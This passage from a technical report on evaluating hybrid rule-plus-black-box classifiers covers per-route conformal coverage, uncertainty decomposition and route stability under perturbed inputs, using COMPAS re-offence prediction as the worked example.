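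These curves also show where to set a separate threshold for each component. Accepting every rule prediction and the easier half of the black box's cases gives an acceptance rate of 85% and a selective error of $50/850 = 5.9\%$. A single threshold on the original merged confidence, set to accept the same number of cases, would give a selective error of about 12%. The developer should choose both thresholds on calibration data.

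The left end of the black box's curve is imprecise because it is based on few cases. A tenth of Model A's deferred cases is 30 predictions, and an error rate of 10% on 30 cases has an interval of roughly ±11 percentage points. The evaluator can show this uncertainty by resampling the test cases, redrawing the curve each time and plotting the range. *Not Just How Much, But Where* used 200 resamples for its intervals.

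## Checking prediction sets, intervals and the sources of uncertainty

A model that abstains from a doubtful prediction gives the user no answer. It can instead return a prediction set, which contains every label the model cannot rule out. In the COMPAS task, the set would contain one label in a clear case and both in a doubtful one. For a numerical prediction such as a house price, the equivalent is an interval. An evaluator can check a set or interval directly by seeing whether it contains the true answer.

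### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction builds sets that contain the true answer at a chosen rate, even if the underlying model is poor. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out the procedure and proves its guarantee. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses the user will tolerate, for example 0.1 for sets that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

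1. Train the model and choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ looks wrong for input $x$. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for $y$.
2. Calculate the score of the true label for each of $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training.
3. Sort these scores from low to high and take the one at rank $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, rounding up. This is the threshold $\hat{q}$.
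4. For a new input, include every label whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

With 1,000 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rank is 901. Suppose the 901st smallest score, which sets the threshold, is 0.85. If the model gives a new person a probability of 0.92 for "no re-offence", the two labels score 0.08 and 0.92, and only "no re-offence" enters the set. If the probability is 0.80, the scores are 0.20 and 0.80, and both labels enter. With two classes, a set containing both labels amounts to an abstention. A set can also be empty. If the threshold were 0.05 and the probability 0.90, the scores would be 0.10 and 0.90, and neither label would enter.

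The sets then contain the true label with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. This holds because the new case's true-label score is equally likely to take any place among the 1,001 scores, so it is in the lowest 901 with a probability of at least 901/1,001, just over 90%. A poor model has the same guarantee as a good one but needs larger sets to meet it.

The argument assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption. It fails if the population changes or if the calibration cases were also used for training.

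A permutation test can detect some failures of exchangeability. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) applied this test to four planning models, each trained for a different region. The test compares a model's errors in its own region with its errors in a new one, then shuffles the region labels 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. It rejected exchangeability for two of the four models. The other two results are only weak evidence that exchangeability holds, since the models had only 12 calibration cases each.

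The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. For a particular calibration set, true coverage varies around the target with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)}$. With a 90% target, this is about 1 percentage point for 1,000 cases and 4 points for 50. With only 12 cases, the threshold is the largest of the 12 scores, and about one calibration set in twenty gives a true coverage below 78%.

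### Coverage, size and the interval score

Coverage means little without the average number of labels per set, because a model that always returns every label has perfect coverage. For intervals, the equivalent measure is the mean width.

The interval score combines coverage and width. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ and a true value $y$, it is

$$
\text{IS} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).
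$$

A 90% interval for a house price might run from \$200,000 to \$260,000. If the house sells for a price in that range, the score is the interval's width, 60 (in thousands of dollars). If it sells for \$270,000, the miss of 10 is multiplied by 20 and added to the width, for a score of 260. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true 5th and 95th percentiles.

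### How pooled coverage hides a gap

Suppose Model A's sets, built with the pooled threshold of 0.85, contain the true label for 900 of the 1,000 test cases. The two components could share those 900 like this:

| Model A | Cases | Sets containing the true label | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 700 | 672 | 96% |
| Black box | 300 | 228 | 76% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The rules predict correctly in 665 cases. One rule has a cautious confidence of 0.80, so the prediction sets for its 70 cases contain both labels and therefore cover the 7 cases it would have got wrong. The black box is overconfident. Its confidence is above 0.85 for all but a dozen cases, so nearly all its sets contain only one label, and that label is wrong about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for its coverage is about ±5 percentage points, so chance does not explain the shortfall.

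The gap could be wider still. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *SAGE-CP*, prove that if overall coverage is at least $1-\alpha$, a route that handles a share $\pi$ of cases has a coverage of at least

$$
\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\alpha}{\pi}\right),
$$

and that no better bound is possible. For Model A's deferred cases this floor is 67%. At 95% transparency the floor is zero, because the sets could miss the truth in every deferred case and still reach 95% overall.

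Their experiments found large gaps in coverage, though in a different kind of system. They used four image classifiers in sequence, with easy images leaving after the first and harder ones going on to others. Across ten datasets, a pooled threshold with a 90% target gave 90.0% coverage overall, but coverage on the worse of the two routes averaged 62.3%, and on photographs of pets it was 31%. The gap was under 2 points on two datasets. On one of these, photographs of aircraft, the easy images had the lower coverage, so an evaluator can't assume that coverage is always worse for the deferred cases.

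### A separate threshold for each route

Mondrian conformal prediction calculates a separate threshold for each group of cases. When the groups are routes, the threshold is the 631st of 700 calibration scores for Model A's rules and the 271st of 300 for its black box. The ranking argument then holds within each route, so each has its own 90% guarantee.

In Akhtar and Tanveer's tests, this raised the average coverage of the worse route from 62.3% to 88.7% and cut the gap between routes from 32 to 2.5 percentage points, without changing the classifiers or the routing. The 88.7% is consistent with the guarantee because the smaller of two noisy estimates tends to fall below the target.

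This also made the sets larger, raising their average size from 1.89 labels to 2.21, and from 1.04 to 2.62 on a dataset of flowers. Model A's sets would grow too. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that its black box is wrong on 15 of the 150 cases where it is more confident and on 60 of the other 150. The 271st score then falls in the less confident half, and all the cases in that half get both labels. Coverage for deferred cases rises from 76% to 95%, and their average set size from 1.04 to 1.5. Half of the sets don't narrow the answer to one label, which is reasonable for cases the black box gets wrong 40% of the time.

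The developer has to finalize the router before calibration. If someone redraws a rule's conditions after seeing which calibration cases it got wrong, the cases it still covers will look easier than new cases will be, and the threshold will be too low. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) explains more generally that using the data to select cases breaks exchangeability. In a simulation in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025), every existing way of selecting calibration cases missed the target except one that used a fixed rule.

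The developer may try any number of routers on data separate from the calibration set. Akhtar and Tanveer prove that this needs no correction if the final router is frozen before calibration and uses only the inputs. If confidence decides the route, the developer has to split the calibration set, using one part to recalibrate and choose the routing threshold and the other to set the conformal thresholds.

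Splitting by route also requires more calibration data. Each group needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases, which is nine for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. With fewer, the method has to return every label. At 95% transparency, it takes about 180 calibration cases to get nine deferred ones, and even then true coverage varies by about 9 points between calibration sets. When Akhtar and Tanveer divided their images into four routes, the smallest had 13 calibration cases on average, and in 27 of 50 runs at least one route had fewer than nine.

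Calibrating by route guarantees coverage for each route, but not for other groups, such as people under 30. Mondrian groups cannot overlap, as *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) points out, so a developer who wants both guarantees must either split each route by age or use a method that allows overlap. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers such a method. It also lets a case belong partly to a group, which would suit a router that sends a case partly to each component.

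### Why rules give coarse sets

A rule assigns the same confidence to every case it captures, so a list of five rules produces only five scores for its predicted labels. Suppose each rule captures 140 of 700 calibration cases, and its confidence, fixed beforehand, matches its accuracy on those cases.

| Rule | Right, out of 140 | Score of the predicted label | Coverage of all 700 if the threshold is here |
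|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 0.007 | 19.9% |
| 2 | 137 | 0.021 | 39.4% |
| 3 | 135 | 0.036 | 58.7% |
| 4 | 131 | 0.064 | 77.4% |
| 5 | 123 | 0.121 | 95.0% |

For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 631st score, 0.121. Every case then gets its predicted label, and coverage is 95%. The next lower threshold would give 77.4% coverage and leave every case under rule 5 with an empty set. No threshold gives coverage between these two values. The usual guarantee that coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$ applies only when scores rarely tie.

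Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a randomised version that reaches the target exactly. It draws a random number $\xi$ between 0 and 1 for each new case and keeps a label with score $s$ if

$$
\frac{\#\{S_i > s\} + \xi\,(\#\{S_i = s\}+1)}{n+1} > \alpha,
$$

where $S_i$ are the calibration scores. For rule 5, 35 scores are higher and 123 are tied, so the label survives when $\xi$ is above 0.28. About 28% of the people under rule 5 would get an empty set by lottery. That brings coverage down to 90%, but two people with the same record and the same rule could get different answers, which defeats the purpose of a readable rule. It seems better to accept the extra coverage and report it.

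Another option is to break the ties with a finer score, such as the black box's probability for each label. The guarantee holds for any score fixed in advance, but using this one would make the sets for covered cases depend on a model people can't interpret.

Some researchers have combined conformal prediction with rules. *Conformal Rule-Based Multi-label Classification* (2020) argues that rules are a natural source of scores. *Reliable Classification with Conformal Learning and Interval-Type 2 Fuzzy Sets* (2025) builds a set from each rule separately, but takes the threshold from the scores of the whole classifier because computing one for each rule could require too much computation. The guarantee therefore does not apply to each rule individually.

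With a short rule list, a separate threshold for each rule is easy to compute but adds little, because a single rule's prediction set carries no more information than its error count. If a two-class rule has 140 calibration cases and the target is 90%, its prediction set contains only the rule's own label when the rule classified at least 127 of those cases correctly, and both labels otherwise. Rules 1 to 4 pass this test and rule 5 fails.

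### Numerical predictions

Ties are rarely a problem when the outcome is a number. The usual score is the absolute error $|y-\hat{y}|$, which gives the interval $\hat{y} \pm \hat{q}$. Even if a rule predicts the same average price for every house it captures, the true prices differ, so the scores do too. If each route has its own threshold, all intervals from the rules share one width and all intervals from the black box share another.

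Other models output a standard deviation for each prediction, and researchers have proposed many ways to check it. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 metrics on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, using ensembles of five neural networks.

Wibbeke and colleagues first ranked the datasets by each metric. On the real data, the metrics fell into two main groups. One consisted mostly of proper scores, such as the interval score, and the other of metrics that use bins or a series of coverage levels. Some metrics in one group partly reversed the rankings produced by metrics in the other. They then applied four recalibration methods to the real datasets and counted changes of more than 3%. For nearly every combination of method and dataset, at least one metric improved while another got worse, so a developer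 could make almost any recalibration look successful by choosing the metric afterwards.

To find out which metrics to trust, they generated predictions with correct standard deviations and then distorted them in four ways. A good metric should get worse each time. Two did so most dependably. The coverage width-based criterion is

$$
\text{CWC} = w\left(1 + \mathbb{1}\{c < \lambda\}\, e^{-\eta(c-\lambda)}\right),
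$$

where $w$ is the mean width divided by the range of the outcome, $c$ is coverage, $\lambda$ is the target and $\eta$ sets the penalty for falling short, here 50. The expected normalized calibration error sorts predictions into $B$ bins by stated standard deviation and compares this with the actual error in each bin:

$$
\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\text{RMV}_b - \text{RMSE}_b|}{\text{RMV}_b}.
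$$

RMV is the root of the mean stated variance, and RMSE is the root of the mean squared error. CWC was the most stable, but Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE for general use because it has no penalty to set and isn't tied to a single coverage level. They advise using at least 500 to 1,000 cases.

The experiment may underestimate how well the proper scores work. One distortion multiplied every prediction by 0.9, and the study counts the resulting improvement in several proper scores as a mistake. But the study created each prediction by adding noise to the true value, and shrinking a noisy prediction can bring it closer to the truth, in which case the score should improve. For example, if the true value is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared error falls from 1 to $0.01 \times 4 + 0.81 = 0.85$.

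CWC is also flawed because it multiplies everything by the interval width, so intervals of zero width get a perfect score of 0 even if they never contain the true value. It is safe to use only if coverage is reported separately.

For a hybrid, both metrics need to be calculated separately for each route. CWC applies no penalty when overall coverage is 90%, but for a black box with 76% coverage the penalty term is $e^{7}$, or about 1,100. Opposite errors in the two components can cancel in ENCE, as they can in ECE. Suppose both components predict a standard deviation of 10, but the rules' actual error is 6 and the black box's is 15.8. If the rules handle 70% of cases, the pooled error is 10 and ENCE is 0. Calculated by route, ENCE is 0.40 for the rules and 0.58 for the black box. Model A's 300 deferred cases would be too few for a dependable ENCE by the study's standard.

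### Noise and lack of knowledge in a rule

A set or interval shows how much uncertainty there is but not where it comes from. For a rule, the number of cases it covers gives a rough indication of the source. In *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions*, Abeyrathna and Hafver (2025) trained a small rule-based model to predict bankruptcy from the records of 250 companies. Among those with average competitiveness, 52 survived and 4 went bankrupt. A rule that predicts survival for this group has an error rate of 4/56, or 7.1%, and Wilson's method gives a 95% interval from about 3% to 17%.

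The 7.1% error rate estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the width of the interval reflects the epistemic uncertainty. With ten times as many companies and the same error rate, the interval would shrink to 5–10%. These counts come from the training data, so the evaluator should use held-out cases for a rule found by a search.

Abeyrathna and Hafver measured uncertainty differently, by drawing 100 random versions of the model and counting their votes. Most versions predicted bankruptcy for the average companies, although 93% of those companies survived. For a rule this simple, the observed survival rate was a better guide than the votes.

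Some of the apparent noise in a rule's predictions may come from the rule's own limitations. *HybridFlow* (Van Katwyk and Bergen, 2025) discusses the same problem in neural networks that predict a number and its variance. Where such a network fits poorly, the noise it estimates includes its own errors. (The paper's "hybrid" pairs a model of the noise with a separate predictor, and neither part is meant to be readable.) In a hybrid with rules, comparing the black box's errors with the rules' errors on the cases the rules cover shows how much of the noise is avoidable. For Model A, the black box makes 28 errors on these cases and the rules make 35. If that difference is more than chance, at least a fifth of the rules' errors come from ignoring useful features.

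### Disagreement within the black box

A black box has no case count for a single input, so researchers usually train several versions and measure how far they disagree. The standard formula uses entropy, which for two classes is

$$
H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).
$$

It runs from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for a fair coin. If $M$ versions give probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ with mean $\bar{p}$, then

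$$
\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}.
$$

A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), calls this decomposition standard for selective prediction and for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Here it is for three sets of five versions:

| Probabilities from five versions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
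|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The first two rows have the same average probability, 0.6, but more data of the same kind would probably not help in the first case and might help in the second.

The third row shows a problem that Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Only one of the five versions expresses any doubt, yet the formula attributes two thirds of the uncertainty to noise. The row's epistemic share of 34% is the largest that five probabilities averaging 0.98 can give. With 20 versions and the same average, the largest possible share is 66%. This limit applies when the aleatoric part is below $1/M$ bits, where $M$ is the number of versions. For five versions, that means a typical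 confidence above about 0.97. Christensen and colleagues prove where the limit lies for two classes and conjecture it for more.

In experiments with image classifiers, the epistemic share of the uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest networks. The aleatoric part was often better than the epistemic part at detecting images from classes left out of training, even though the epistemic part is supposed to detect them.

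Other criticisms concern the measure itself. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports findings that the epistemic term is not at its highest under complete ignorance, and that estimates of it do little better than chance when outcomes are noisy. That is a serious concern for a task like predicting re-offending. The paper prefers a decomposition of variance:

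$$
\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m-\bar{p})^2.
$$

For the third row of the table, this gives an epistemic share of 8% instead of 34%. Anyone reporting the share should therefore state both the formula and the number of versions. Neither formula detects a fault that all the versions have in common, such as a missing feature.

### Uncertainty about the route

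Once a hybrid is trained, its route for a given input is usually certain, but it is uncertain whether another training run would have sent the input elsewhere. Retraining tests measure this kind of arbitrariness in detail. Akhtar and Tanveer mention 2026 work by Fang and Nalisnick on a related question, the uncertainty of a router that divides decisions between a model and a human expert.

The entropy formula can be used to measure how much the route affects the answer. Suppose half of the retrained hybrids send a person to a rule that gives "no re-offence" a probability of 0.95, and half send them to a black box that gives it 0.60. The average probability is 0.775, which has an entropy of 0.77 bits. The components' own entropies average 0.63 bits, so the route accounts for the other 0.14 bits. If both components gave 0.95, the route would contribute nothing, even though the hybrids were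 still evenly split between the two routes. This measure extends the general formula and is not established for hybrids, and the same criticisms apply to it.

### What an evaluator can validate

Coverage, error rates and interval scores compare predictions with observed outcomes. Nobody observes the true probability behind an outcome, so estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty need indirect tests.

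*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a condition under which an aleatoric estimate equals the true average noise across inputs that the model treats alike. Testing this requires repeated outcomes at the same input. Each person has only one outcome, but tabular data often contain people with identical recorded features. If such people re-offend with probability $\eta$, two of them have different outcomes with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. Suppose outcomes differ in 90 of 500 separate pairs, or 18%. The aleatoric term in the variance formula should then average about 0.09 for these people, and a black box whose estimate averages 0.05 underestimates the noise. The check works only for combinations of features common enough to repeat.

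An evaluator can test whether the estimate of epistemic uncertainty responds to missing knowledge. Christensen and colleagues left three classes out of training and checked whether uncertainty was higher for them. With the COMPAS hybrid, one could train several forests without anyone under 24 and see whether they disagree more about that age group. If they don't, their disagreement is no use as a warning about people unlike those in the training data. Greater disagreement would show that the measure reacts in the right direction but would not verify its size.

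Wibbeke and colleagues regard simulation as the most promising way to check the size of uncertainty estimates. An evaluator could keep the real COMPAS inputs, generate outcomes from known probabilities and repeatedly train the hybrid on this data. Comparing each component's estimates with the known values would show whether the estimates are too high or too low, at least for outcomes that behave like the simulated ones.

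## Testing whether changed inputs or changed data alter the result

Correcting a single conviction in a COMPAS record can move a person from a rule to the forest. Checks of accuracy, confidence and prediction sets use each record as it stands, so they cannot measure how often such small changes alter the outcome. To measure this, an evaluator has to change the records and run the hybrid again.

The data as a whole can also change, even if every record is correct. A court may start to see younger people, or a hospital may replace a measuring device. The hybrid then receives a different mix of cases from the one in its test set.

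### Measures for changed inputs

Let $N(x)$ be the set of versions of an input $x$ that the model should withstand, including $x$ itself. Robust accuracy is the share of test cases for which the model is right on every version:

$$
\text{RA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{f(x') = y_i \ \text{for all } x' \in N(x_i)\}.
$$

For numerical inputs, researchers usually define $N(x)$ as all inputs within a distance $\gamma$ of $x$. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and counts a case as an error if any input within that distance produces an error.

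The label-flip rate is the share of cases whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. An evaluator can therefore measure it on unlabelled records.

If an evaluator makes one small change to each of Model A's 1,000 test cases and 80 predicted labels change, the label-flip rate is 8%. With two classes, every flip turns a correct prediction wrong or a wrong one correct. If 52 of the 80 go from correct to wrong, then 838 of the 890 correct predictions stay correct, and robust accuracy is 83.8%. Accuracy on the changed cases alone is higher, at 86.6%, because it also counts the 28 wrong predictions that became correct.

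An evaluator who tests only one change per case can miss a harmful one. Robust accuracy measured on sampled changes can therefore overestimate worst-case accuracy, and testing more changes can only lower the estimate or leave it the same.

The certified radius avoids this problem for a single prediction. It is a distance from the input within which the label provably cannot change. The nearest input with a different label may be much farther away, since many proof methods underestimate the safe distance.

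### Choosing realistic changes

Limiting input changes to a fixed distance works better for images than for tables, because one year of age and one prior conviction are not comparable amounts, and many combinations of values cannot occur. For tabular data, it is better to start with the kinds of errors found in real records.

To estimate measurement error, the evaluator can have a second clerk re-enter a few hundred records and check how often the two versions differ and by how much. If the count of prior crimes differs by one in 6% of records and the age almost never differs, the test should change the count far more often than the age. For a laboratory value, the manufacturer's stated precision or repeated measurements provide the same information.

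Rounding matters most when a rule's threshold is a round number. If nurses round blood pressure to the nearest ten and a rule applies at 140 or above, many patients will have a recorded value of exactly 140. Changing the rule to "above 140" would reroute all of them, and a new device that reports 139 instead of 140 might do the same.

Evaluators should test how the software handles missing values, as well as how the model does. Some programs treat any comparison with a missing value as false, so the rule doesn't apply and the case may reach the black box. Others fill in a typical value, and a rule may then handle the case. If a program stored unknown criminal records as zero, the first rule in the COMPAS hybrid would predict no re-offence for everyone aged 30 or over whose record was unknown. The evaluator should delete values in patterns that occur in practice, such as all the fields from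 one missing form together.

A test that changes inputs has to change linked fields together, such as age and date of birth. The change must also leave the true outcome the same. A clerical error doesn't change the person, so a change in the model's label is a fault. But a person who really has one more conviction may carry a higher risk, so a different label could be correct.

In one experiment, Detavernier and De Bock used a simpler method, in which each feature value had a fixed probability of being replaced by another chosen at random. This is easy to repeat on any dataset with discrete features, but it is a harsh test. With 13 features and a probability of 20%, only about one record in eighteen stays intact, and a count of one prior crime is as likely to become thirty as two. They applied the method to training data to imitate learning from a different population, and it suits that purpose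 better than checking single records.

It also helps to grade the changes by severity and report the results for each grade separately. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) does this for questions to language models, using five grades that range from typing errors to added irrelevant context. For tabular data, the grades could start with rounding, followed by single-step errors, missing fields, and several errors at once.

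### Counting route flips

The log of each test case already records its route, so the evaluator only has to record it again after the change. For the 1,000 changed cases above, the result might be:

| | Same label | Different label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same route | 860 | 30 | 890 |
| Different route | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The route-flip rate is 11% and the label-flip rate is 8%. The label changes in 45% of cases where the route flips (50 of 110), but in only 3.4% of the other cases (30 of 890).

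The switch between components doesn't necessarily explain this difference, because any model might change its label on cases near a rule's threshold. To check, the evaluator can run the black box on both versions of the 50 records in which route and label changed. If the black box gives both versions of a record the same label, the switch of component produced the change. If it gives them different labels, the label would also have changed had the black box been used throughout. If the black box gives the same label to both versions in 40 of the 50 records, most of the instability comes from disagreement between the components, and the developer could reduce it by making them agree better near the thresholds.

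A test that compared only labels would miss the 60 cases where the route changed but the label did not. In these cases, the change of route adds or removes the readable reason, so someone who appeals might receive a rule under one version of the record and nothing comparable under the other. The stated confidence also comes from a different component. If an organisation has staff recheck only the deferred cases, the change of route determines whether anyone looks at the case.

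The direction of the flips also matters. If 70 of the 110 go from a rule to the black box and 40 go the other way, transparency falls from 70% to 67%. If 55 go each way, transparency stays at 70% despite the same number of flips, so stable transparency doesn't show that individual inputs kept the same route.

The explanation for a prediction can change even when the same component makes it. For example, a 45-year-old with one prior crime falls under the third COMPAS rule. If that conviction turns out to be a clerical error, the first rule applies instead, giving the same label but a different explanation. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines routing stability as the average movement of the routing decision under changes that should not matter. This definition includes such cases because the routing decision can be the leaf of a tree. The paper also suggests shifting values that lie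 close to a learned split. This is a good way to find unstable cases, but the resulting flip rate applies only to borderline cases, not the whole population.

Results for other kinds of routed system suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to route stability. Huot and colleagues measure how often a router sends a reworded question to the same language model as the original. When the available models were specialists, routers that copied the choice made for the most similar past questions were most accurate but had the least stable routes. A router that was itself a prompted language model stayed stable under every level of change.

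A low label-flip rate can also mislead. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) tested a small image classifier that passes a photograph to a larger one when its confidence is below 0.7. On sequences of 30 increasingly degraded versions of each photograph, accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, yet they report that labels became more stable from frame to frame. The deferral rate dropped from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, so the small classifier was labelling photographs that it should have passed on. The paper's text says the flip rate counts changes in the deferral decision, but the formula counts changes in the label, so the paper gives no route-flip rate.

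Hybrids that route cases by confidence, such as the one Wielinga and Heyninck built, could fail in the same way. A router that uses rule conditions cannot become overconfident, but a wrong input value can put a case on the wrong side of a threshold.

### The exact distance to a route flip

For threshold rules, an evaluator can calculate how far any input is from a route flip without sampling changes. The thresholds divide the possible inputs into boxes, and every input in a box takes the same route. The COMPAS rules use only age and prior crimes, so there are twelve boxes (taking the second rule's "24–30" to end at the thirtieth birthday):

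| Age | No priors | 1–3 priors | 4–5 priors | Over 5 priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 24 | forest | forest | forest | forest |
| 24–29 | forest | forest | forest | rule 2 |
| 30 or over | rule 1 | rule 3 | forest | forest |

The distance to a route flip is the distance to the nearest box with a different route. A 45-year-old with two priors would go to the forest if they had two more convictions or were sixteen years younger. An error of one conviction cannot change this person's route or label, because the third rule would still apply. For a 27-year-old with six priors, one fewer conviction would change the route.

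Measuring how far an input is from breaking the conditions of its own rule isn't enough, because the input may then fall under another rule. The 45-year-old with one prior conviction would leave the third rule if that conviction were removed, but would then fall under the first rule. Reaching the nearest deferred box would take three more convictions.

Earlier rules in a list can also shorten the distance to a change of label. Take this invented list:

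```
if more than 5 prior crimes:   re-offence
else if age 30 or over:        no re-offence
else:                          black box decides
```

A 45-year-old with five prior convictions is fifteen years above the second rule's minimum age of 30, and that rule sets no limit on convictions. But one more conviction triggers the first rule and reverses the label. Because the first rule takes precedence, the second rule applies only to people aged 30 or over with at most five prior convictions. A calculation that used only the second rule's printed conditions would miss this limit on convictions.

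Listing every box becomes impractical with many features, because the number of boxes multiplies with each one. Heile and colleagues keep a list of only the boxes that make up the deferred region, and discard impossible ones, such as a box that requires an age both under 20 and over 25. The distance from an input to the deferred region is then

$$
d(x) = \min_{s}\sum_{j}\Big(\max\{0,\,L_{sj}-z_j\}+\max\{0,\,z_j-U_{sj}\}\Big),
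$$

where $s$ runs over the deferred boxes, $L_{sj}$ and $U_{sj}$ are the limits of a box for feature $j$, and $z_j$ is the input's value. A feature that a box does not restrict adds nothing. The same formula, with the boxes of the covered region, gives the distance from a deferred input to the nearest rule. Heile and colleagues use the distance to weight training records and don't report it as a measure of robustness, but it needs no alteration to serve as one.

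To add up differences across features, they replace each value by its rank in the data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two prior convictions rank at 0.56 and four at 0.73, while ages 45 and 29 rank at 0.80 and 0.45. A 45-year-old with two prior convictions is then 0.17 from the deferred region on convictions and 0.35 on age, so $d(x) = 0.17$, the smaller of the two. A category that the box excludes adds 0.5. Ranks reflect how common values are, not how often clerks record them wrongly, so a test of recording errors is more informative if it divides each difference by the typical size of an error.

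No similarly simple calculation exists for most black boxes. Each tree in a forest also divides the inputs into boxes, but the forest's vote depends on which box the input occupies in every tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have $8^{100}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of leaves. Most are impossible, but there is no short general way to list the rest. In a related result, Heile and colleagues prove that for some forests that decide by majority vote, any equivalent rule list must contain a rule whose number of conditions is at least half the number of trees times their depth. For 100 trees of depth three, that rule has at least 150 conditions, while a chain of defer trees of the same depth never needs more than three conditions per rule.

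Neural networks don't provide a list of boxes to search either, but verification software can often prove a certified radius for them. A search for harmful changes can then show how much larger the true distance might be. When features are whole numbers and the changes are small, the evaluator can run the model on every allowed version of a record. If each feature can stay the same or move one step up or down, five features give 243 versions per record, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

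When a hybrid model defers an input to its black box, the label is guaranteed not to change if the perturbation is smaller than both the black box's certified radius and the distance to the nearest rule with a different label.

### Deliberate changes

People may also alter inputs on purpose. Montreuil and colleagues studied learning-to-defer systems, in which a router assigns each case to a model or to one of several experts. They found that small alterations could send cases to the wrong expert or overload one expert, and they proposed a training method that made the router more resistant. *Forced Deferral* (2026) measures such manipulation in cascades of language models by the share of inputs that reach the stronger model and by the accuracy of the whole system.

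Neither study tested a hybrid with readable rules, but both support measuring the route separately from the label, because manipulation can raise costs or overload reviewers without making any label wrong. Random changes are a weak test because an attacker would choose the most harmful change. The exact distance to a route flip covers that worst case if the evaluator calculates it over only the features that outsiders can influence. In a loan application, these might include the stated income but not the repayment history that the lender holds.

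### Robustness and uncertainty as scores for single predictions

A prediction can also be fragile because the model is slightly wrong. Detavernier and De Bock measure this fragility with an approach they call robustness quantification. They surround the probability distribution a classifier has learned with a set of similar distributions, then enlarge the set until some distribution in it predicts a different class. The size of the set at that point is the robustness of the prediction. Unlike uncertainty scores, which try to estimate how wrong the model is, robustness measures how wrong the model could be before the prediction changed, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the truth.

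The formula in the first section, $r = \Delta/(1+\Delta)$, is their global version, in which any part of the distribution may change. The local version keeps the structure of the model. For naive Bayes, which multiplies the share of each class by the share of each feature value within that class, it alters every share separately. Suppose there is one feature. The predicted class has a share of 0.6 and the observed value occurs in half of its members, giving $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$. For the other class the product is $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.10$. The local robustness $\varepsilon$ is the solution of

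$$
(0.4+t)(0.25+t) = 0.30, \qquad t = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},
$$

which gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.19$. The prediction holds as long as errors affect less than 19% of each share.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, first compared robustness with uncertainty on artificial data with three classes and four features. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 records, with and without a shift between the training and test populations, using 100 training sets for each combination. They then ranked 1,000 test predictions by each score and plotted accuracy as they accepted more of them. With the larger training sets and no shift, the two kinds of score ranked the predictions about equally well. As the training sets shrank and the shift grew, the uncertainty scores became much worse at ranking, while the robustness scores remained effective in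 all but the most extreme case.

Detavernier and De Bock's 2026 comparison used 14 public datasets of 148 to 3,000 records, including credit, medical and student data. It added generative forests, which model the joint probability of features and class. They compared two robustness scores with six uncertainty scores by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. Local robustness had the largest area on 6 of the 14 datasets for naive Bayes and on 7 for generative forests. When they trained naive Bayes on only 50 records and corrupted a fifth of the feature values, local robustness had the largest area on 9 datasets.

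By these counts, local robustness performed best most often, but in the ordinary setting an uncertainty score still performed best on at least half of the datasets. The global score did badly on some datasets. On a dataset of heart scans, its area for naive Bayes was 0.57, compared with about 0.95 for the uncertainty scores. The global score is higher for more common inputs, so it may have ranked common but doubtful cases above rare but clear ones.

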